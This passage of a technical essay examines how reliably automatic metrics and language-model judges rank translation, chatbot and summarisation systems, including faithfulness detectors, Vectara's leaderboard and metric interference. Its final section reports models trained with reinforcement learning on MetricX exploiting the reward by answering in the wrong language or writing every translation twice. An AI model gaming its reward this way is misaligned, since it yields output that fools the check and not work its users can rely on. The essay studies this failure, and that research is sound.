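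The 90 per cent figure may be too favourable to BLEU, though, because Microsoft had used BLEU to decide which new versions to send to human raters, according to the 2021 paper. The data therefore left out versions that people would have liked but that had lower BLEU scores. BLEU had the highest accuracy of the paper's 12 metrics on successive versions, at 99.4 per cent, but only 90.7 per cent on comparisons with other companies' systems. COMET had about 98 per cent on both.

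The thresholds may also be out of date. Every metric was less accurate on the systems from 2022 and 2023 than on those from 2019 to 2021. CometKiwi-22's accuracy fell from 84 to 75 per cent and BLEU's from 74 to 61 per cent. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the newer systems may be closer in quality, but the later data also covered more subjects and used a different rating procedure. Almost none of the systems were based on large language models. Anyone using a gap threshold for current systems or another task would need to re-estimate it.

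### Judges that compare chatbots

The same pattern appears in summarisation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, proposed computing Kendall's τ only on pairs of systems whose metric scores are close. They tested this on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. For pairs less than 0.5 points apart, about the typical improvement of a new system over earlier ones, the ROUGE-1 ranking had almost no relation to the human ranking. The human ratings measured relevance and completeness, not faithfulness.

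*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to popular language-model judges. One of them is AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with a fixed reference model's answers. The chatbot's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins, and a widely used version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models.

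| Benchmark | τ, all pairs | Typical gain in recent papers | τ, pairs closer than that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 2 points | 0.196 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 points | 0.207 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 2 points | 0.384 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 points | 0.076 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 points | 0.349 |

Ignoring ties, AlpacaEval's τ of 0.869 means it orders about 93 per cent of pairs as people do. A τ of 0.196 corresponds to about 60 per cent. For pairs less than 5 points apart, τ was 0.517, and for those less than 10 points apart it was 0.730. According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90 per cent of recent papers on a popular family of training methods reported only AlpacaEval results, so many of the improvements in those papers may not have been real.

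Part of the problem is the small number of prompts. With 805 comparisons, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of up to 1.8 points from chance alone. A gap of less than 2 points is therefore hard to distinguish from noise, even if the judge's individual verdicts are good. More prompts would reduce this error, but not the error caused by differences between the judge's preferences and people's.

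Xu and colleagues also selected pairs of systems with close judge scores, but people may have seen a clear difference between the systems in some of those pairs. This selection is right for a developer who sees a 2-point gain in the judge's score and wants to know whether to believe it. It is less suited to testing whether judges fail on systems that really are similar.

The choice of reference model made little difference to the main result. Xu and colleagues reran AlpacaEval with 20 reference models, strong and weak, and agreement on close pairs was low with all four strength groups. On another benchmark, WildBench, combining three reference models seemed to help, with a τ of 0.455 for pairs less than 2 points apart. But WildBench shared only 21 models with Chatbot Arena, and few pairs of them were that close.

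Judges are also hard to compare when they rank only a few systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges' rankings of nine systems with a ranking from human votes. Two judges had a τ of 0.889, two had 0.667 and one had 0.167. The judges at 0.889 agreed with the human ranking on only four more of the 36 pairs of systems than those at 0.667. All five values were within the range produced by a simulation that kept each judge's error rate but distributed the errors at random. The rankings alone therefore couldn't show whether a judge was biased towards particular systems or merely inaccurate.

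Agreement doesn't always collapse when systems are close in quality. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024) tested metrics on 12 systems that correct English grammar, using windows of four neighbouring systems, as Mathur and colleagues had. Older metrics' correlations with human ratings were often zero or below. GPT-4's stayed fairly high and stable, apart from one marked dip in one of the two sets of ratings.

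The range formula predicts this. With a prompt that emphasised fluency, GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.974 over all 12 systems, against 0.697 for ERRANT, a widely used metric that compares corrections with a human's. If the spread shrinks to a quarter of its size, the formula gives 0.73 and 0.24. A small improvement in an already high correlation can therefore matter a lot when systems are close in quality. But windows of four systems are as unreliable here as they were in translation, and because the windows overlap, they aren't independent evidence.

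### Faithfulness judges

Chatbot Arena and the grammar data both measure which output people prefer, and a judge of preference may behave quite differently from a judge of faithfulness. The largest comparison of faithfulness rankings comes from *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* by Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025). They organised a shared task in which systems answered questions from web passages and cited a passage for each sentence. Human assessors and GPT-4o judged whether the first cited passage supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all. Across the 45 submissions, the human and GPT-4o rankings had a τ above 0.79, which means they ordered roughly nine in ten pairs of submissions the same way.

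GPT-4o was much more lenient than the human assessors. It labelled 18 per cent of the sentences as having no support, compared with 35 per cent for assessors who had not seen its labels. The similar rankings suggest that this leniency was spread fairly evenly across systems.

But one of the two scores behind the rankings counts every sentence without a citation as unsupported, whoever the judge is. Both judges would give a low score to a system that often left out citations, which makes agreement on that score easier. The submissions also came from many teams and probably varied a good deal in quality, as WMT's did in 2019.

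A brief literature search found no study that tests faithfulness judges specifically on many systems of similar quality, but we can calculate how hard such comparisons would be. Suppose one chatbot gives unsupported answers 10 per cent of the time and another 12 per cent. The table shows roughly how many answers from each chatbot a judge would have to label for a 90 per cent chance of ranking them correctly, assuming it makes errors at the same rate on both.

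| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers needed per chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 800 |
| Good | 90% | 95% | 1,400 |
| Poor | 50% | 70% | 45,000 |

The poor judge ranked four chatbots correctly in the earlier example, where their error rates were 10 points apart. Here it flags 32.0 per cent of the better chatbot's answers and 32.4 per cent of the other's, so only a very large sample would reveal the difference. Labelling 45,000 answers automatically may still be affordable.

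When systems are this close, a judge that makes slightly more errors on one chatbot than on the other can reverse their ranking, and scoring more answers would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. If the good judge's specificity is 95 per cent on the better chatbot and 97 per cent on the worse one, it will flag 13.5 per cent of the better chatbot's answers and 13.4 per cent of the other's.

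A small experiment suggests that real judges can differ between systems by much more than that. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) had two models turn short lists of facts into sentences. The models were T5-Large, an older model trained for the task, and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent general-purpose model. A human annotator checked 110 outputs from each against the facts, a second person settled disputed cases, and two judges labelled the same outputs.

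| | T5-Large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful outputs according to people | 14 | 9 |
| Flagged by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 | 6 |
| Of these, correct | 11 | 1 |
| Flagged by GLM-5.3-Flash | 14 | 2 |
| Of these, correct | 11 | 0 |

Humans counted 14 unfaithful outputs from T5-Large and nine from Nemotron, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.36). Both judges detected 11 of T5-Large's 14 but almost none of Nemotron's nine. T5-Large mostly garbled names or contradicted the facts, which the judges detected. All nine of Nemotron's errors were plausible additions that the facts did not support.

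The counts are small, and the person who settled the disputes could see the judges' explanations, which may have made the judges look better than they were. Even so, either judge would have misled a developer into concluding that Nemotron was clearly more faithful, when people could not establish a difference. A simple test that treats the two sets of outputs as independent finds a significant difference between one judge's 21 and 6 flags, and between the other's 14 and 2.

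## What happens when errors are rare and subtle

As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors are probably plausible additions like Nemotron's, which lowers a judge's sensitivity. Better models also make fewer errors, so even if a judge's accuracy stays the same, a growing share of the answers it flags will be sound.

### Detectors and newer summarisers

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) provides the best early evidence that newer models' errors are harder to detect. Its benchmark, AggreFact, combines nine datasets in which people labelled machine-written summaries of news articles as consistent with the article or not. The paper groups the summaries by the kind of model that wrote them. The oldest models predate the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The middle group contains early Transformers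 such as GPT-2, and the newest contains the best summarisers of the time, such as BART and PEGASUS.

The table gives balanced accuracy for five of the nine detectors on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. Each detector that produces a graded score had a separate cutoff for each group, so a shift in its scores between groups can't explain the drop.

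| Detector | Oldest models | Early Transformers | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| ChatGPT, yes-or-no prompt | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

All nine detectors were less accurate on the newest group than on the oldest. The average drop was about 13 points, or 10 for the five that didn't use ChatGPT. Tang and colleagues explain that the old summaries often had obvious faults, such as repetition. Because the oldest models wrote 70 per cent of the test summaries, a single overall figure hid most of the decline. QAFactEval's three results, weighted by the number of summaries, average about 76 per cent, which is 14 points above its accuracy on the models people were using.

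The pattern did not hold on XSum, a dataset of very short summaries, where six of the eight detectors did slightly better on the newest models than on the oldest. But accuracy on both groups was poor, at 50 to 68 per cent. XSum summaries reword the article heavily and contain more errors, so they were hard to check whichever model wrote them. A newer model's summaries are therefore harder to check when the model stops making the obvious errors that the detector was good at finding, not simply because the model is newer.

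### Summaries on which detectors disagree

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on summaries from more recent models and picked difficult cases. Ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, summarised the same passages. Five popular detectors then labelled the summaries, and the researchers kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After further filtering, 75 passages and 750 summaries remained.

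Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspect words in each summary and gave them one of three labels. "Unwanted" meant the passage contradicted the claim, or the claim was neither supported nor true. "Benign" meant the passage didn't support the claim but common knowledge or sensible reasoning did, and "questionable" meant readers might reasonably differ. Each summary as a whole received the worst label given to any part of it.

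Even specialists often missed errors when they worked alone. In some cases their first-round agreement was no better than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0). After they discussed their differences, alpha rose to 0.749 for telling unwanted summaries from consistent ones, but was lower with borderline labels included.

Bao and colleagues treated unwanted and questionable summaries as unfaithful and the rest as faithful. The most accurate detector was Ragas with GPT-4o, at 62.3 per cent balanced accuracy. GPT-4o with a simple prompt reached 56.2 per cent, and the best version of MiniCheck reached 55.2. For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70 per cent of the mistakes were unwanted summaries that the detector had labelled faithful.

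These figures are close to chance partly because of how the researchers chose the summaries. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, their average accuracy on it must be 60 or 40 per cent. FaithBench is therefore a poor measure of how often detectors are right on ordinary summaries. But many of its summaries were probably difficult to judge, since OpenAI's o1-mini, which was not used to select them, reached only 61.2 per cent.

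### Current judges

A later judge, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, did much better on the same summaries. It is given human-labelled summaries of the same passage before it labels a new one. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0 per cent this way, compared with the 58 to 59 per cent that Bao and colleagues got from o3-mini with ordinary prompts. However, the method requires human labels for every source text. That is practical for a leaderboard that reuses the same passages, but a hospital can't label several summaries of each new patient's record before checking the next one.

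The most recent figures for judges without such help come from Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. They compared gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model, with cheaper "decision models", which return only a label and a probability. On 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, 943 of them unfaithful according to the human labels, three judges had almost identical balanced accuracy:

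| Judge | Faulty answers it missed | Sound answers it flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |

Labelling the whole set cost 9 cents with pplx and $10.97 with gpt-6-sol (last column). But pplx misses five times as many faulty answers as gpt-6-sol, though it raises far fewer false alarms.

The answers in RAGTruth come from older models, so all three judges might miss more errors in current output. But some of gpt-6-sol's false alarms may be real errors that the original annotators missed, since a later revision of RAGTruth found errors in hundreds of answers they had marked as clean.

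Nobody seems to have published a large test of 2026 judges on the answers of 2026 models. The closest evidence is a very small sample, the 110 Nemotron outputs from Priyanka and colleagues. GPT-5 missed about a third of the ungrounded answers on FACTS Grounding with the better of its two prompts, so a low miss rate on RAGTruth may not hold for other material.

### Wrong numbers, missing negations and swapped names

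Ordinary test sets contain too few wrong doses or missing negations to measure how well a metric detects them, but WMT's challenge sets can include as many as their writers like. A typical item pairs a correct translation with a copy that contains one planted error, and the metric passes if it gives the correct version the higher score.

Word overlap is a poor guide to how serious such an error is. In a 100-word translation of a medicine leaflet that otherwise matches the reference exactly, changing "5" milligrams to "50" in the middle lowers BLEU from 100 to 97.4, because one word, two word pairs, three three-word sequences and four four-word sequences no longer match. Changing "tablet" to "pill" in the same position lowers the score by the same amount. Deleting the "not" from "do not take with alcohol" gives 97.5, slightly higher than the score for the harmless synonym.

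Trained metrics and judges can weigh word changes differently, but the 2025 challenge sets still exposed major weaknesses in them. The weaknesses Lavie and colleagues list include high scores for fluent text unrelated to the source, systematic gender bias, and unstable scores on very bad or unusual translations.

The 2025 round also had a task in which automatic scorers marked the exact characters of each error and rated it as major or minor. They still performed much worse than human annotators, and their results varied widely between languages. Lavie and colleagues give an example in which a system translates the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" as "I don't speak Spanish!" A scorer could reasonably give this 25 out of 100. But if it gave that score because of "I" and missed "Spanish", it might give a high score to a translation whose only error was the wrong language.

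Faithfulness detectors also miss some kinds of error more often than others. Tang and colleagues compared summaries that misused a name or other noun phrase found in the article with summaries that introduced one the article didn't contain. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, all nine detectors caught the invented noun phrases more often. QAFactEval, for example, flagged 79 per cent of the summaries with an invented noun phrase but only 56 per cent of those with a misused one. When a summary attributes one politician's statement to another, both names are in the article, so a detector has to work out who said what. On XSum, however, six of the eight detectors compared did worse on the invented noun phrases.

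Liu and colleagues' results suggest that current judges are uneven too. Their decision model jev missed about 21 per cent of the unfaithful RAGTruth answers, 49 per cent of the documents with an inserted self-contradiction, and 81 per cent of the contradictions in step-by-step reasoning. The last two tests require the judge to detect that two statements can't both be true, but they don't measure faithfulness because they involve no source text.

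A single sensitivity figure therefore depends on the mixture of errors in the test. A hospital could make a challenge set from a few hundred drafts that clinicians had already found faithful. Its staff would alter a dose in some, remove a negation in others and swap two names in the rest, then count how many errors of each type the judge flagged. Imitating the plausible additions that Nemotron made would be harder, so good results on planted errors wouldn't guarantee good results on natural ones.

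### Reversing a ranking when errors are rare

When 30 per cent of a system's answers are unsupported, most of a reasonably good judge's flags are correct. As that share approaches zero, nearly all the flags become false alarms, and the flag rate approaches 1 − specificity. A judge with 95 per cent specificity would flag about 5 per cent of answers from a system that never made an unsupported claim.

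Suppose 2 per cent of system A's answers are unsupported and 1 per cent of system B's. The judge catches 80 per cent of the unsupported answers from each. Its specificity is 95 per cent on A and 94 per cent on B, whose style differs. For 10,000 answers from each system, the expected counts are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 200 | 100 |
| Unsupported answers flagged | 160 | 80 |
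| Sound answers flagged | 490 | 594 |
| All flagged answers | 650 | 674 |
| Flag rate | 6.5% | 6.7% |

System B makes half as many errors as A, but it looks slightly worse.

The earlier formula for the share of answers that a judge flags also gives the difference in specificity that would cancel B's lead. If the judge's sensitivity is the same on both systems, and p_A and p_B are the shares of their answers that are unsupported, setting the two flag rates equal gives a difference of

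(sensitivity + specificity on A − 1) × (p_A − p_B) / (1 − p_B)

In the example this is 0.75 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.76 percentage points. If the error rates were 20 and 10 per cent, the judge's specificity would have to differ by 8.3 points to hide the improvement. With rates of 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, a difference of 0.075 points would be enough. B halves the error rate in each case, but the improvement is much easier to hide when errors are rarer. Good systems also span a narrower range of quality, which lowers a metric's correlation with human ratings.

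The judge's specificity could easily differ by a percentage point between two systems. A difference in answer length alone might cause this, since a judge that fails an answer over any flagged claim raises more false alarms on longer answers. If it wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of supported claims, it will pass 95.1 per cent of faithful answers with ten claims and 94.2 per cent of those with 12.

Systems also differ in how much harmless background they add. In FaithBench, a benign addition was the worst fault in 21 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, compared with 8 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. If a developer accepts such additions but the judge flags them, the judge will raise more false alarms on Claude's summaries.

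The judge's instructions also affect the number of false alarms. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examined 900 question–answer pairs in which a correct answer might go beyond the reference answer. Labelling methods that applied a strict faithfulness rule erred mostly by rejecting correct answers. Prompting the judges to assess factual correctness instead greatly reduced this bias in most of them. That prompt would be wrong for a hospital that wants notes to contain only what the patient said.

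### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara runs a well-known public leaderboard for faithfulness in summarisation. Each model summarises the same articles, and Vectara's own detector, HHEM, gives every summary a score between 0 and 1. The leaderboard counts any summary below 0.5 as a hallucination and reports the percentage for each model.

In August 2025, the six best models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had hallucination rates of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 per cent. The test had about 1,000 articles, so a gap of 0.1 percentage points was about one summary. With a test of that size, a rate of 0.8 per cent has a standard error of about 0.3 points from chance alone, so even a perfect detector could not have ranked these models reliably.

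Vectara saw the clustering and launched a harder version in late 2025. It has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3 per cent. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6 per cent.

WMT's organisers made a similar change to their translation test in 2025. They used software to select source texts likely to be difficult, and human raters judged only the half on which the systems' translations differed most. Harder texts produce enough errors to compare systems, but the error rates no longer measure how often a system goes wrong on everyday documents.

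With 7,700 articles, a gap of about 0.6 points near the top of the new leaderboard is larger than chance would usually produce. The detector's errors are now the bigger concern. In its announcement, Vectara describes HHEM 2.1 as better than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations. On FaithBench, however, its balanced accuracy was 55.3 per cent, slightly below GPT-4-Turbo's 56.0. The published scores imply that it caught roughly 17 per cent of the unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of the others.

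Those were unusually hard cases, and Vectara may have improved the detector since, but a more recent result also suggests that it misses a lot. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, an online table of benchmark results, lists an unspecified version of a Vectara detector in March 2026 with 100 per cent precision and 26.9 per cent recall. Every answer it flagged was unfaithful, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the unfaithful ones.

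If HHEM behaved like that on the leaderboard, a system with unsupported claims in 12 per cent of its summaries would have a published rate of about 3.2 per cent. A system with unsupported claims in 15 per cent would have a published rate of 3.0 per cent if its errors were subtler and HHEM detected only a fifth of them. The worse system would then rank higher, even with no false alarms. Vectara's launch announcement doesn't give HHEM's sensitivity or specificity for each system, so readers can't rule this out.

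At such a low sensitivity, a small difference in HHEM's false alarm rate between two models could cancel a real lead. If HHEM catches 27 per cent of faulty summaries and passes 99 per cent of sound ones, a difference of about 0.3 points in the false alarm rate cancels a true gap of one point in how often the models produce faulty summaries. Neighbouring positions on the leaderboard are therefore weak evidence about which model is more faithful.

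The ten-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro is harder to dismiss, but it may not mean that Gemini 3 Pro invents more facts. Vectara's prompt forbids models from inferring anything or using their own knowledge, and several models known for long reasoning scored badly. They may be adding conclusions that many readers would accept. Similarly, Ding and colleagues found that far more of GPT-5's sentences fell into the disputed categories than were plainly unfaithful.

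Refusals can also affect the ranking, because Vectara calculates the rate only from articles that the model agreed to summarise. Suppose a model would make unsupported claims in 40 per cent of the hardest twentieth of the articles and 3 per cent of the rest. Its rate would be 4.9 per cent if it attempted them all and 3 per cent if it declined the hardest ones. Vectara publishes answer rates so that readers can notice this. Its chart of leading models included only those that answered at least 95 per cent of the time, a threshold this model would just meet if it declined the hardest twentieth.

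### How accurate a judge would have to be

Judges are improving as well. When Atasoy and colleagues re-examined news summaries, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both inexpensive models given a short prompt, matched the original labels on 86 to 89 per cent of summaries. After the researchers revised the disputed labels, agreement rose to between 90 and 96 per cent, partly by extrapolation. But the summaries came from older systems, and in one of the two datasets, passing every summary would have matched 82 per cent of the original labels.

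Better judges may well learn to catch subtle errors, since a model can compare a draft with its source as closely as a person can. Rare errors are a harder problem, because a judge's specificity has to keep rising as the systems improve. If one answer in 1,000 is unsupported, 10,000 answers contain ten errors. The table covers two current judges, using their RAGTruth results, and three hypothetical ones. The last column gives roughly how many answers per system a judge would need for a 90 per cent chance of ranking a system with a 0.1 per cent error rate above one with 0.2 per cent, assuming that the judge is equally accurate on both.

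| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags in 10,000 answers | Correct flags | Answers needed to rank two systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 94.1% | 71.2% | 2,887 | 9 | 1,600,000 |
| pplx | 68.5% | 96.8% | 327 | 7 | 250,000 |
| Imaginary | 90% | 99% | 109 | 9 | 46,000 |
| Imaginary | 90% | 99.9% | 19 | 9 | 9,500 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 10 | 10 | 4,900 |

Although gpt-6-sol and pplx have the same balanced accuracy, gpt-6-sol needs more than six times as many answers because its false alarms add so much noise.

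A 0.1 per cent error rate can reasonably be called visible if at least half of the judge's flags are correct. A judge with 90 per cent sensitivity needs a specificity of about 99.91 per cent to meet that standard. To rank a system with a 0.1 per cent error rate above one with 0.2 per cent, the judge's specificity on the two systems must also differ by less than about 0.09 percentage points.

A judge that returns probabilities could reach a higher specificity by flagging only the answers to which it assigns the highest probability of error, but it would miss more errors. How many more depends on how well its confidence predicts its mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that decision models were overconfident and that their confidence separated correct from incorrect decisions only moderately well. A very strict cutoff might therefore discard many correct flags.

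Showing that a judge had reached 99.91 per cent would also be difficult. For 95 per cent confidence, people would have to confirm that about 3,300 answers were fully supported, and the judge would have to pass every one. The human labels would need to be almost free of mistakes. Seo and colleagues judged 6.7 per cent of the labels they audited to be wrong, and at that rate even a perfect judge would appear to make far too many errors.

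Human reviewers could partly make up for a judge's limited specificity by reading only the answers it flags. With the 99 per cent judge in the table, they would read 109 of the 10,000 answers and find nine of the ten errors. They would still need to check some of the unflagged answers to estimate how many errors the judge had missed.

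## What happened when translation systems were tuned to their metrics

The tests described so far apply metrics to finished systems, but translation developers have also used metrics to build their systems. At first they used them to set a few internal weights, and later to filter training data, choose between candidate translations and reward a model during training. A system built this way can pick up whatever the metric wrongly rewards, and the same metric then can't reveal the problem. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it *metric interference* when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it.

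### From BLEU tuning to data filtering

The statistical translation systems of the early 2000s combined several component models. One scored how well the phrases matched the source, another scored how natural the output was, and another adjusted the output's length. The system multiplied each score by a weight, added up the results, and chose the translation with the highest total. In 2003 Franz Josef Och proposed choosing the weights that gave the best score on BLEU or another metric, using a set of sentences with reference translations. When he tested the tuned systems on new sentences, the system tuned to a given metric usually did best on that metric.

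Tuning systems to BLEU became standard practice. Because only a handful of weights were tuned, there was probably little room to exploit BLEU's weaknesses, but a system tuned to BLEU still had an unfair advantage over one tuned to something else when the two were compared on BLEU.

A metric has more influence when it selects the training data. Pombal and colleagues started with 10 million sentence pairs and trained four copies of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on 80,000 pairs each. One copy got a random sample. Each of the others got the pairs that one reference-free metric scored highest. These are the results for English–Chinese:

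| Training pairs chosen by | BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 21.7 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.2 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 24.2 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 23.1 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

All three filtered models beat the random one on every metric in the table, including BLEU, which wasn't used for filtering, so filtering probably did improve the translations. But on each of the three filtering metrics, the model trained on that metric's selection scored best, so the table doesn't show which filter is best.

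### Choosing among candidate translations

A language model can produce many translations of a sentence if it chooses each word with some randomness. The simplest way to choose between them is *reranking*, in which a quality estimation metric scores every candidate against the source and the system outputs the highest-scoring one.

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* chooses the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the others. It needs a metric *u* that compares a translation with a reference, and it uses the other candidates as references. If there are *n* candidates, the system outputs the candidate *y* with the highest value of

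(1 / (n − 1)) × Σ u(y, y′)

where the sum runs over every other candidate *y′*. The reasoning is that the candidates are a sample of what the model considers likely, so the one closest to the rest carries the lowest expected loss, or "risk".

Suppose a system produces these three translations of a medical instruction:

- A: "The patient should stop taking the tablets today"
- B: "The patient should stop the tablets today"
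- C: "The patient should keep taking the tablets today"

For simplicity, let the metric be twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two sentences. A and B share seven words and have 15 in total, so their score is 14/15, or 0.93.

| Candidate | Overlap with A | Overlap with B | Overlap with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.93 | – | 0.80 | 0.87 |
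| C | 0.88 | 0.80 | – | 0.84 |

The system outputs A, and the dangerous candidate comes last. But if B had been "The patient should keep taking her tablets today", C would have won with an average of 0.88 against 0.81 for the other two. The method can remove an occasional mistake but not one that the system makes most of the time. A better metric than word overlap would separate "stop" from "keep" more sharply, but it would still compare the candidates only with each other.

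Pombal and colleagues tested the method with Tower-V2-7B, a translation model, using 20 candidates for each passage. BLEURT is a trained metric that, like COMET, compares a translation with a reference. The results are again for English–Chinese:

| How the system chose its output | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word at each step | 43.2 | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with COMET | 39.8 | 40.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 |
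| Minimum Bayes risk with BLEURT | 38.9 | 39.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 |

Choosing translations with COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point. According to the curves that Kocmi and colleagues fitted in 2024, people would agree with a gain of that size more than 90 per cent of the time. But BLEU fell by 4 points and BLEURT fell slightly, so a developer could report a clear improvement or a clear decline depending on the metric. In the three other translation directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, the trained metrics all agreed on whether the output had improved, though this may partly reflect shared errors.

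### Why a related metric doesn't solve the problem

The usual advice is to evaluate a system with a different metric from the one used to build it. A simple model shows that how well this works depends on whether the two metrics make the same mistakes.

Suppose a system picks the translation with the highest metric score from 20 candidates for a passage, and each score is the translation's true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, the scores have a standard deviation of √2 points. The highest of 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen translation scores about 1.87 × √2, or 2.64 points, above an average candidate. On average, half of that gain, 1.32 points, is real quality. The other half is error, because picking the highest score favours candidates whose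 scores happen to be too high.

A second metric has errors of the same size. If they are unrelated to the first metric's errors, the second metric will show the true gain of 1.32 points. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of ρ, it will show

2.64 × (1 + ρ) / 2

If ρ is 0.5, this is 1.98 points, so the second metric overstates the improvement by half. COMET, BLEURT and MetricX have similar designs and were trained on similar human ratings, so their errors are probably correlated to some extent.

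Scores on individual passages are consistent with this. Pombal and colleagues first tested an ordinary improvement by replacing Tower's 7-billion-parameter version with its 70-billion-parameter one. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70 per cent of passages. When they instead used COMET to select the smaller model's output, agreement fell to around 63 per cent, and on about a third of passages COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET's scores, though somewhat less.

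Human ratings provide stronger evidence than a surface metric like chrF, since disagreement with chrF alone proves little. In WMT's 2024 data, Pombal and colleagues found that COMET's scores were similarly distorted relative to human ratings for a system that had used COMET to choose its output. Automatic metrics ranked that system, a version of Tower, first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not.

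Language-model judges have the same weakness. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, an open judge with 7 billion parameters, to choose Chinese–English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06. A second judge's rating also rose slightly, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Both judges were small, and a current model might choose better.

### An attempt to correct the scores

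Pombal and colleagues also proposed a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET scores from four other metrics' scores, using translations that no metric helped to choose. When COMET did help to choose a translation, MintAdjust replaces the inflated COMET score with its prediction. The method needs no human ratings.

They tested it on the 2024 Tower system, using soft pairwise accuracy to measure how closely each scorer's ranking matched people's. The second column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

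| Scorer | Tower against all systems | Tower against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET, used to choose the output | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

The adjustment made almost no difference across all systems and a small difference among the strong ones. COMET, the metric used for tuning, also did slightly better than the metrics a careful developer would have used instead.

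One reason may be that MintAdjust relies mostly on trained metrics, whose scores are inflated too. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656. Its advantage may be partly luck, because it was the best of 18 variants that Pombal and colleagues compared on the same data. The test also involves only one affected system. Pombal and colleagues say that human ratings for this kind of research are scarce.

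### Reinforcement learning

Choosing among 20 candidates can only produce a translation that the model might have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can lead to outputs it would otherwise almost never have written. Pombal and colleagues expected interference to be strongest when a metric directly chooses the output, and in their experiments it was stronger in that case than with data filtering. But they didn't test reinforcement learning, which has produced the most extreme failures. They cite a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues in which systems trained to maximise BLEURT produced absurd translations with high scores.

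In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve translation into languages with few human translations. Because they had no reference translations, they used a reference-free metric as the reward. Their main experiments used LLaMAX3, an open model that covers about 100 languages. The model wrote eight translations of each sentence, MetricX scored them against the source, and training made the translations with above-average scores more likely.

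When MetricX was the only reward, the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 8 to 92 per cent. MetricX measured whether the meaning matched the source but not whether the text was in the requested language. Other outputs paraphrased the source in its own language. A much smaller model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can work with or without a reference translation, and it apparently scored the second copy as if it were the reference.

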